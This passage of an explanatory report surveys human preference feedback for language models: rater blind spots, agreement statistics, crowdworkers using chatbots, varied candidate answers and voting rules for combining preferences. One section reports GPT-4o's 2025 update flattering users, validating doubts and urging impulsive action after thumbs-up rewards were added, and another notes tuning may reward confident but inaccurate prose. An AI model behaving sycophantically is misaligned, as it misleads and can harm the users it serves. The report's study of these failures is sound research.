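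None of the measures distinguishes standard French from regional French. A word from Marseille or Dakar counts towards varied vocabulary like any other, so the results don't show whether visitors reward or penalise such words.

### Errors in confident prose

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether tone makes mistakes harder to notice. They gave models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or with authority, then had Prolific workers check the answers for errors. The workers were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves for comparison.

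| Tone of the answers | Crowd reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, while the crowd found the fewest there. The researchers' figures are rough, because they checked no more than about 60 answers in each tone and knew what they were testing for, but their error figure for authoritative answers is more than ten times the crowd's. Confident answers also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Preference tuning on such scores could therefore make a model sound more confident without making it more accurate.

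*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered difficult questions after seeing an AI's answer. When the AI gave no explanation or sources, they agreed with it 78.2% of the time if it was wrong and 67.2% of the time if it was right. They also spent less time on the wrong answers. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people could answer in a pilot, so people would not usually find wrong answers more convincing than right ones, but developers most need reliable feedback on questions that people find hard.

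One remedy is to have raters go through a list of possible errors before giving an overall score. Hosking and colleagues found that the scores then matched the reported errors more closely. This cannot help with errors that raters fail to notice, and the raters in this study missed most of the factual ones. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-motivated raters instead, but did not test the idea. Ordinary people who live in a region may be the best judges of claims about its customs or words.

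### When users rewarded flattery

A chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons could, in principle, collect feedback from speakers of every dialect, but they can also reward a model for telling people what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this excessive eagerness to please sycophancy.

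The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the votes probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also seems to have contributed in some cases.

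OpenAI's checks before the release did not prevent the mistake. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and sided with the users. The user trial had much the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied on whether people liked the answers. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

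OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before releases and would let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials looked good. Earlier the same week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its fuller account contains no measurements of sycophancy before or after the update, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the votes and how well the remedies would have worked.

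### What agreement between raters means

Developers often judge the quality of feedback by how far raters agree. Simple percentages can mislead, because people who answer at random will sometimes agree. Krippendorff's alpha, a widely used statistic, corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is how often two ratings of the same answer differ. Dₑ is how often two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that alpha suits crowdsourced data because it works even when ratings are missing or some raters have done more than others.

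Suppose two people say whether each of ten answers sounds natural in their dialect. Both say yes to four answers, both say no to another four, and they split on the last two, so Dₒ is 0.2. Their 20 ratings include ten yeses and ten noes, and two ratings drawn at random would differ 2 × 10 × 10 / (20 × 19) = 52.6% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.526, or 0.62. Now suppose both say yes to eight answers and they split on the other two. They still agree on 80% of the answers, but with 18 yeses and two noes, two ratings drawn at random would differ only 18.9% of the time, and alpha falls to −0.06.

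The same thing happens in real data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), raters answered yes only 11.8% of the time when asked whether an answer was complete. Their agreement was 0.41 by Fleiss' kappa, a relative of alpha, but 0.85 for the same ratings by Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each verdict is. A developer who discarded every question with a low alpha could lose the questions about rare words and unusual grammar.

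Even when the verdicts are evenly balanced, alpha does not distinguish careless raters from raters who want different things. If half the raters come from one region and half from another, and the two groups unanimously choose opposite answers to every question, two raters picked at random will agree about half the time. Alpha will then be close to zero, as it would be if everyone had tossed a coin. Calculating alpha separately for each region would reveal the split, because it would be 1 in both. Another test is to ask people the same question twice. People with settled preferences will mostly repeat their choices, while people tossing coins will change theirs half the time. compar:IA's published data doesn't allow either test, because it has no user IDs or record of where people come from.

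Much of the disagreement in preference data seems to be real. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several raters had judged each pair of answers. They set aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, sometimes more than one for a pair. They cited differences in length for 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, ambiguous prompts for 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers for 14% and 24%.

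Researchers usually average several people's ratings to make them more reliable. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, a single rater's grades had an alpha of 0.57, while panel averages scored 0.80 on a related measure of reliability. Averaging works well against carelessness, but it also hides real differences between raters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models scored one answer above the other by about as much when raters were divided as when they agreed. When the researchers instead trained models to predict a range of possible rewards for each answer, the models got better at identifying disputed pairs, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

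### Checks on attention

Developers and researchers also test directly for careless raters. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers rated it below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors in the misplaced answers, which should have been equally accurate. A bad first impression seems to have affected their other judgements.

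Attentive raters may lack the knowledge to judge a text correctly. Workers from the same site missed most of the factual errors in confidently worded text, and a rater can pass every attention check and still wrongly judge African American English to be offensive.

Screening can also be expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several, and the researchers had to discard the work of 23 out of 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable judgements from $40.98 to $93.33. The same number from local students cost $68.75. The students were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English, but the trial was too small to be sure of the difference. An experiment on word preferences had a similarly high exclusion rate, 46.8%. Such screening could make a crowd less diverse if people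 who are less fluent in the standard variety fail the checks more often.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some workers now pass the job to a language model. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers asked to summarise medical abstracts used AI to do it, though this was a laborious task that a chatbot could do easily. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowds said they had seen AI-written ones.

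Suspected AI use varies greatly between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey about drones on two sites in July and August 2025, with about 50 Americans on each. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. These were 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may not have been separate people.

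Direct observation gives a much lower figure for ordinary work on Prolific. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. A language model compared their ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records, which covered 712,930 tasks completed between December 2022 and February 2026, and identified the tasks on which they had used ChatGPT for their answers. Although 68% of the workers had done this at least once, it happened on only 1% of tasks. The true figure for this group may be higher, since about three quarters of them also used other AI services, which the researchers could not see. But people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than other workers do.

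Multiple-choice questions do little to stop workers from using AI. About half of the AI-assisted tasks in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and 55% involved personal matters such as attitudes and preferences. Prolific's AI detector covers only open-ended questions. None of these studies looked specifically at people comparing chatbot answers, but nothing about that task makes it harder to give to an AI.

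The top 5% of workers produced 64% of the AI-assisted tasks. This matters for feedback datasets in which a few people do most of the work. About 20 people supplied 80% of the data for Anthropic's HH dataset. In a similar pool, if one of the 20 main contributors used AI for every judgement, that would affect about 4% of the comparisons.

AI use also makes the data more uniform. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment on Prolific in which summaries classified as AI-written scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity to one another, compared with 27.1% for the rest. These summaries also kept more of the important keywords, so a developer who checked only for quality would have preferred them.

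Xu and Malkin found the same uniformity when they asked people whom they would like to have dinner with. Of 46 participants who had probably used AI, 16 named a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Of the other 153, only one named a scientist, and many chose a relative or friend. If a rater uses a chatbot to write or correct an example answer in her dialect, the chatbot may remove the wording the project wanted from her. If she uses it to choose between two answers, the dataset records the chatbot's choice as hers.

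Asking people not to use AI reduces its use somewhat, as does making it harder to use. Veselovsky and colleagues cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9% by asking workers directly not to use AI and showing them the text as an image they could not copy. But the direct request also led to summaries with fewer important keywords, even among those that people had apparently written themselves. In Xu and Malkin's study, four of 50 Prolific participants appeared to use AI without a request to avoid it, and none of 50 did with one, a difference that could be chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave irrelevant or one-word answers.

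Catching AI use afterwards is difficult too. Many of the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues treated unusually fast work as a warning sign. In Xu and Malkin's study, however, the people who had probably used AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though this difference could be due to chance. Workers have little to lose by using AI. They were paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted tasks that Sehgal and colleagues observed, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking workers across many tasks instead of checking one answer at a time. In their data, removing the 5% of workers who used AI on the most tasks would have cut the share of assisted tasks from 1% to 0.4%, if a platform could have identified those workers in advance.

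## What happens when all the answers on offer are alike?

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, so a set of similar answers can hide what they want. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that speaks to their faith, while others would prefer a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious rater can only pick the one she minds least, and the dataset records nothing about her faith. Adding more religious raters would not help, because they would be choosing among the same secular replies.

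Their paper appeared in 2025, and they revised it in February 2026. It includes a survey of 15,000 people, a test of 21 models, a training experiment and the dataset itself. The survey respondents and the dataset's 3,603 raters are different groups, and the training experiment used an AI judge instead of people.

### Two dimensions of values

Zhang and colleagues measured how far answers differ in their values using two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. In that survey, people in many countries answer questions such as how important God is in their lives and whether abortion is ever justifiable. Inglehart and Welzel used factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies a few underlying scales from the correlations among many answers.

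| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional or secular-rational | Religion, family ties, deference to authority, national pride | Reason, individual choice, acceptance of social change |
| Survival or self-expression | Economic and physical security, with little trust or tolerance of outsiders | Environmental protection, gender equality, tolerance, a say in decisions |

In a trial with about 200 people in each country, these two dimensions separated people's preferences more clearly than gender roles or individualism did.

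### What 15,000 people chose

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender, education and region. Respondents saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" or a request for a wedding toast, and picked one of four short answers to each. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four. The researchers selected three of them, one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced between the two. The fourth was the model's default answer.

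A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. In every country, people's averages clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. The countries looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts were ordinary and non-political. On such prompts, recruiting raters from more countries might add less variety than recruiting a wider range of people within each country.

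These scores exclude cases where someone chose the default answer. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers excluded the default because it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave people two answers of that kind to choose from. Including it shifts the scores towards self-expression, though many people in each country remain on the survival side.

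The exclusion also leaves little data on each person. About 14 of a respondent's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, so an American who chose the default 61% of the time would have made only five or six other choices, or about three per dimension. Someone who made three choices at random among the three remaining answers would land exactly in the middle of a dimension only 26% of the time. Some of the variety in the survey must therefore be due to chance, and measuring how much would require repeated questions.

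### What 21 models wrote

The 21 models answered the same prompts in their own words, 20 times each. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced answer from the survey. On the survey's answers, it matched the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' averages fell in the quarter of the chart that combines secular-rational and self-expression values.

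Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. This figure is the share of people who, on both dimensions, scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model, so their values fall within or beyond the models' range. It does not mean that people would reject 59% of a model's answers, since Americans usually chose Llama's default.

The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce an essay on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement in English, and about free information and saving time in Hindi.

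Sets of four answers better reflect what raters would see. Averaged across the models, only 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% a survival answer. Zhang and colleagues summarise these values as missing in 60–80% of cases, although their averages imply 85% for traditional values and 70% for survival values.

### Is the sameness more general?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for any similarity between answers, not just similar values. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers, and the researchers measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models were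 asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

The models do repeat themselves, but less than those scores suggest. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but Jiang and colleagues describe that figure as only a guide to the scale. For a more suitable baseline, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These typically scored about 0.7 because they shared a topic and a style. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests.

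Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the comparison in each metaphor. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study. Weavers appeared in 13.6% and 3.3%, respectively. Dozens of rarer comparisons made up the rest, and most would seldom appear in a set of four answers.

Neither study shows that people would be more original, and writers have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that AI had written most of the crowd's answers. The Community Alignment survey allows a partial comparison, since people and models responded to the same prompts. But the people chose from prepared answers while the models wrote freely, and people writing their own answers might have shown less variety.

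### Asking for four different answers at once

Developers usually generate candidate answers by sending the model the same prompt several times. The standard way to add variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely. But Zhang and colleagues found no consistent link between temperature and the range of values the answers expressed. High temperatures also damage the text. In an example from *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), raising the temperature to 1.4 made a model's stories more varied but less fluent, with many strings that were not words.

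Sometimes a model prefers one answer so strongly that raising the temperature makes little difference. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests in which every option should have been equally likely, yet models gave the same one more than 94% of the time. In some cases the gap between the favourite and an alternative exceeded 14 on the logarithmic scale that models use. A gap of 14 means odds of *e*¹⁴, or about 1.2 million to one. Temperature divides the gap, so at a temperature of 2 the odds would still be *e*⁷, or about 1,100 to one. The same models could describe the full range of options when asked to do so in a single reply.

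Negatively correlated sampling uses that ability. Including one kind of answer in a set makes another answer of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues achieved this by giving a single model a short instruction that began "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model writes all four answers in one go, so the earlier ones influence the later ones. The instruction doesn't mention religion, security or any other particular value, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

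Separate sampling would need far more answers to do as well. If each answer has a probability *p* of being traditional, then

chance of at least one in four = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴

A 15% chance implies that *p* is about 4%. At that rate, a developer would have to sample 23 answers for a 60% chance of getting a traditional one, far more than a rater could reasonably compare.

The answers also became more varied in ways that the two dimensions don't capture. GPT-4o replied four separate times to a user's message, "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", and each reply began with "Of course!" and asked much the same question. When it wrote four replies together, one suggested spending five minutes on the task and another defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation.

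*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports that repeated sampling often gave little variation, so the researchers told the model which properties each answer should have. In *Rushes* (2026), Xu, Leandro and colleagues used a program to check that the options in a branching-story game were distinct, and also let players write their own.

However, a varied set of answers does not necessarily represent people's views. An answer that Llama writes to express traditional values reflects Llama's approximation of what traditional people want. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a varied set can include viewpoints that nobody in the relevant population supports. Raters can reject a caricature only if the set includes a better answer. The method is also limited to what a model can write on request. Zhang and colleagues argue that models have already learned about other values but leave them out by default.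 Models are much less likely to have learned rare dialect words.

### Does variety help a model learn?

Zhang and colleagues tested this with the opening prompts that Kirk and colleagues had gathered for PRISM. They made three versions, with different candidate answers:

- four answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote separately
- PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models
- four answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together

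GPT-4o then chose the answer in each set that best expressed a target value, such as traditional values. The researchers did this for all four values and ignored the scores from PRISM's raters.

They used the results to steer two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in four ways. Prompt steering adds ten prompts and their preferred answers to the model's instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred answers. The other two methods, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, started from the fine-tuned models. GPT-4o compared each steered model's answers with the original model's on 608 new prompts and judged which better expressed the target value. A win rate of 50% means the steering had no overall effect. The table gives the range of results for the three methods that change the model's parameters.

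| Target value | Written separately by one model | Written separately by 21 models | Written together by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |

Answers written together gave the best result in all 24 combinations of value, method and model size. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as a rise from near chance to about 70–90%, which is fair for three of the values, but results for secular-rational values never exceeded about 70%. The models also learned something about survival values from PRISM's original answers. Prompt steering was less reliable. Even with varied answers, its win rates for survival values were only 43% and 53%.

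The reinforcement learning results are the hardest to interpret. To stop models from collapsing into useless answers, the researchers chose a separate drift penalty, β, for each combination. At low values, models trained on PRISM's original answers replied "no" to almost everything. To steer the larger model towards survival values, they set β to 0.4 for the separately written answers and 0.05 for those written together. The stronger penalty could explain part of the difference in results. With DPO, however, they used the same β for all three versions and saw the same pattern.

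GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the results, which is a less serious problem than it might seem. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it scored 86% for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension. Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors matter little, because the experiment tests whether a model can learn whatever the judge prefers. The failures are convincing because the models learned little from separately written answers even though GPT-4o applied a single criterion throughout. Real raters would also have weighed accuracy, tone and length.

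The successes are weaker evidence. The researchers asked for answers with diverse values and then tested whether models had learned values, which favoured the method. They acknowledge that they would need to show the same benefit for other kinds of preference. Some models may also have learned to announce a viewpoint. After fine-tuning towards secular-rational values, one began its answer about organic food with "From a scientific perspective", and an AI judge might reward the phrase as well as the content. The researchers also did not ask people whether they preferred the tuned models.

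### The dataset and an outside test

Community Alignment applies the method to real raters. Its 233,319 comparisons are in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. The raters lived in the same five countries as the survey's respondents and worked in two periods in 2025. In the first exchange of each conversation, they chose from Llama's default answer and three others that it had written together. In later exchanges, Llama wrote all four answers together. Its instructions were to leave out openings that announce a perspective.

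The typical rater made 67 comparisons over 26 conversations and gave written reasons for some of those comparisons. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so researchers can see how raters disagree. This could help with a weakness in reward models. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that the models' scores matched the average rating less well when people disagreed about an answer. Part of that drop may be statistical, since the averages probably vary less among disputed answers.

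The raters were less varied than the researchers had hoped. In India, 69% were men and 74% were under 35. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English, even to judge answers in Hindi, because the instructions were in English and the auditors needed to read the written reasons. The researchers released a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

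In *PLURAL*, an outside team (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Community Alignment. The model then answered 900 dilemmas, and an AI judge compared its answers with national profiles from GLOBE, a study of managers' values in 62 societies. The training brought the model moderately closer to India's profile but no closer to Brazil's.

Agarwal and colleagues compared Community Alignment with their own dataset, for which language models had turned people's survey answers into invented comparisons. They asked 72 people which answers were more typical of their country's values, those from a model tuned on Community Alignment or those from one tuned on the invented comparisons. Indians favoured the second model 62% of the time and Brazilians 52%, which is indistinguishable from chance. The survey found most of the variety within countries,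 so these tests of national averages may miss much of what Community Alignment contains.

Tuning can also lose differences that are present in the data. Agarwal and colleagues used their dataset to tune a separate model for each of five countries. The models tuned with DPO kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles, compared with 30% for those tuned with supervised fine-tuning.

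## What happens to minority preferences when votes are combined?

Developers usually turn all the votes into one set of rewards and tune one model for everybody, even when raters come from many backgrounds and choose among varied answers. A minority's votes reduce the majority's margin. Whether they have any other effect depends on how developers combine the votes and how strongly they then optimize the model for the rewards.

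### Seventy votes against thirty

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers, and 70 prefer A while 30 prefer B. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these votes best with a reward gap of ln(70/30), or 0.85. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, then after tuning

odds of A to B = (70/30)^(1/β)

As before, β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| β | Odds of A to B | Share of users who get B |
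|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 69 to 1 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 4,800 to 1 | 0.02% |

At β = 1, the model happens to give the two answers in proportion to the votes. At β = 0.1, it almost never gives B, although three in ten raters preferred it.

Adding more raters in the same proportions does not change the table. If 7,000 out of 10,000 prefer A, the ratio is still 70 to 30 and the reward gap is still 0.85. The larger sample only makes the estimate of that gap more precise, cutting its standard error from about 0.22 to 0.02. To get a different result, the developer would have to recruit a different mix of people or combine their votes differently.

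Giving everyone A may still be reasonable, because it pleases 70% of users, while the mixture at β = 1 pleases only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But the other 30% never get the answer they prefer, and the votes don't measure how much they mind.

### What a reward model counts

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the data does not record, a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, provided that raters compare every pair of answers equally often and the data is unlimited. An answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the others. The name comes from an election rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below that candidate.

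A Borda count measures how often an answer wins, not how much anyone gains from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Pell Grants help students from low-income families pay for college, but most of the chatbot's users are well off and would rather read about something else. If mentioning the grants gives each of 20 poorer students ten points of benefit and takes one point from each of 80 richer students, the net benefit is 120 points. But the students would vote 80 to 20 against mentioning the grants, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

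The reward model ranks answers by average benefit when differences between raters act like random noise that affects every answer equally, but it can fail to do so when one group cares unusually strongly about a particular answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone. They don't consider this entirely bad, because a system that gave full weight to strong feelings could end up serving whoever had the most extreme ones.

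With more than two answers, the result also depends on which other answers raters see. In the example of 70 raters who prefer A and 30 who prefer B, suppose the model also writes two weaker versions of B. Everyone prefers the original B to the weaker versions, but the 70 still prefer A to all three, and the 30 prefer all three to A. A wins 70% of the votes against each rival. B wins 30% against A but 100% against each weaker version, for an average of 77%, so B gets the higher reward. Two weaker versions of A would instead raise A's average to 90% and leave B's at 30%. Since models often write several variations on their default answer, the best of these may gain reward just by beating the others, provided raters agree on which is best.

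In the example where B wins, A would have beaten every other answer in a head-to-head vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda counts can fail to select such an answer. It also notes that the comparison with elections is limited, because elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write any number of answers and changes as developers collect more votes.

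Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden differences by training reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. They used Anthropic's HH dataset, in which crowdworkers had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and trained the models without labels showing which criterion applied. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

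Some reward models predict a range of scores for each answer, and ranking answers by the bottom of that range instead of the middle makes them more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the best cautious model. This caution could protect a minority from answers that it strongly dislikes, but it could also penalise an answer in dialect that local people love and everyone else marks down.

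### How much benefit can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far preference tuning can fall short of the best average benefit. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that people choose between answers according to their own Bradley-Terry formulas. A number *k* sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee to keep the ratio of the best possible average benefit to the average benefit achieved below

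(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

The table gives this limit for three values of *k*. The last column gives a ratio that standard preference tuning never exceeds when there is no penalty for drift.

| k | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee any method can give | Ceiling for standard preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
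| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The proof relies on a minority with a strong preference. Suppose that *k* = 5 and that 5% of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 95% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at about 0.02. The minority nearly always votes for its favourite. The majority hardly cares, so it votes against that answer only slightly more often than for it. As a result, the vote between any two answers splits 50/50. The minority's favourite has an average value of 0.05, about 2.5 times that of any other answer, but nobody could tell this from the votes, however many were collected.

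Collecting several comparisons from each person could help, because a method could then look for people who always choose the same unusual answer. The data would have to link each vote to a rater, as PRISM's does and compar:IA's does not. This approach would also need a new method, because Gölz and colleagues showed that the same limit applies to standard preference tuning no matter how many comparisons each person makes.

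Limiting how far tuning can move a model from its starting behavior can make the worst case much worse, and the majority can lose out. Suppose that raters mostly compare answers A and B with a third answer, C, which most people love but the starting model almost never writes. A is the majority's second choice, but a tiny group that adores B can give it slightly more votes against C than A gets. B then gets a higher reward than A. The limit keeps C rare, so the tuned model gives B to nearly everyone. This example depends on a large mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when the two match.

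They also considered an alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in head-to-head votes. They found that it always achieves the best possible guarantee on average benefit. This guarantee does not necessarily protect minorities. With 70 votes for A, 30 for B and no limit on drift, Nash learning would also give everyone A.

All these figures are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues did not measure how much benefit real models lose. The same mathematics applies to arenas that rank models with a single Bradley-Terry formula, so in the worst case the top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one.

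### Choosing a voting rule openly

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose a voting rule deliberately instead of accepting the one built into reward learning. In their example, 23 people rank three options.

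| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Each option wins under one well-known rule. A Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the rule discards the narrowest result, A's win over B, and B comes first.

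In the 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of combining rankings must break at least one of a short list of reasonable conditions, unless it just follows one person's ranking. Developers therefore have to decide which conditions they are willing to break.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest several places to add an explicit voting step. A jury could rank the same answers, and a voting rule could combine the rankings before developers train a reward model. A model could also learn to predict how people with different characteristics would score an answer, and developers could combine its predictions for a representative population. Another option is to use a rule that picks several winning answers and merge them into one reply. For the question about what to bring for "tea", the reply could cover both the drink and the evening meal. Merging works less well when people disagree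 about tone or length.

Some rules for combining scores also make it harder for raters to sway the result by exaggerating. Suppose three raters would honestly score an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the developer averages the scores, the first rater can lower the result from 5 to 4 by giving a 0 instead of a 3. The same change has no effect on the median, which stays at 6.

Another option is to build separate systems for different groups, which Conitzer and colleagues compare to a dinner party splitting up between restaurants. They warn that this can divide people unnecessarily, and that a government may need one system for all its citizens. They argue for these ideas but do not test them. Juries would also be expensive, since projects such as InstructGPT saved money by having one person judge most comparisons.

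### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a single reward model predicts a minority's preferences. GPT-4 supplied the ratings, following written descriptions of two groups with different preferences. The researchers varied the groups' sizes and measured how often the reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Larger group to smaller group | Accuracy for larger group | Accuracy for smaller group |
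|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the decline in the reward model's accuracy at predicting the minority's choices had occurred by the time one group outnumbered the other two to one. From that ratio on, the model was less accurate than random guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a lower limit on what a group loses by sharing a model instead of having one tuned for it alone. Under their assumptions, the limit is proportional to

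ε × (1 − η) / β²

Here η is the group's share of the raters, and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. Small groups with unusual preferences lose the most, and a weaker penalty for drift makes the loss larger, as in the 70/30 example.

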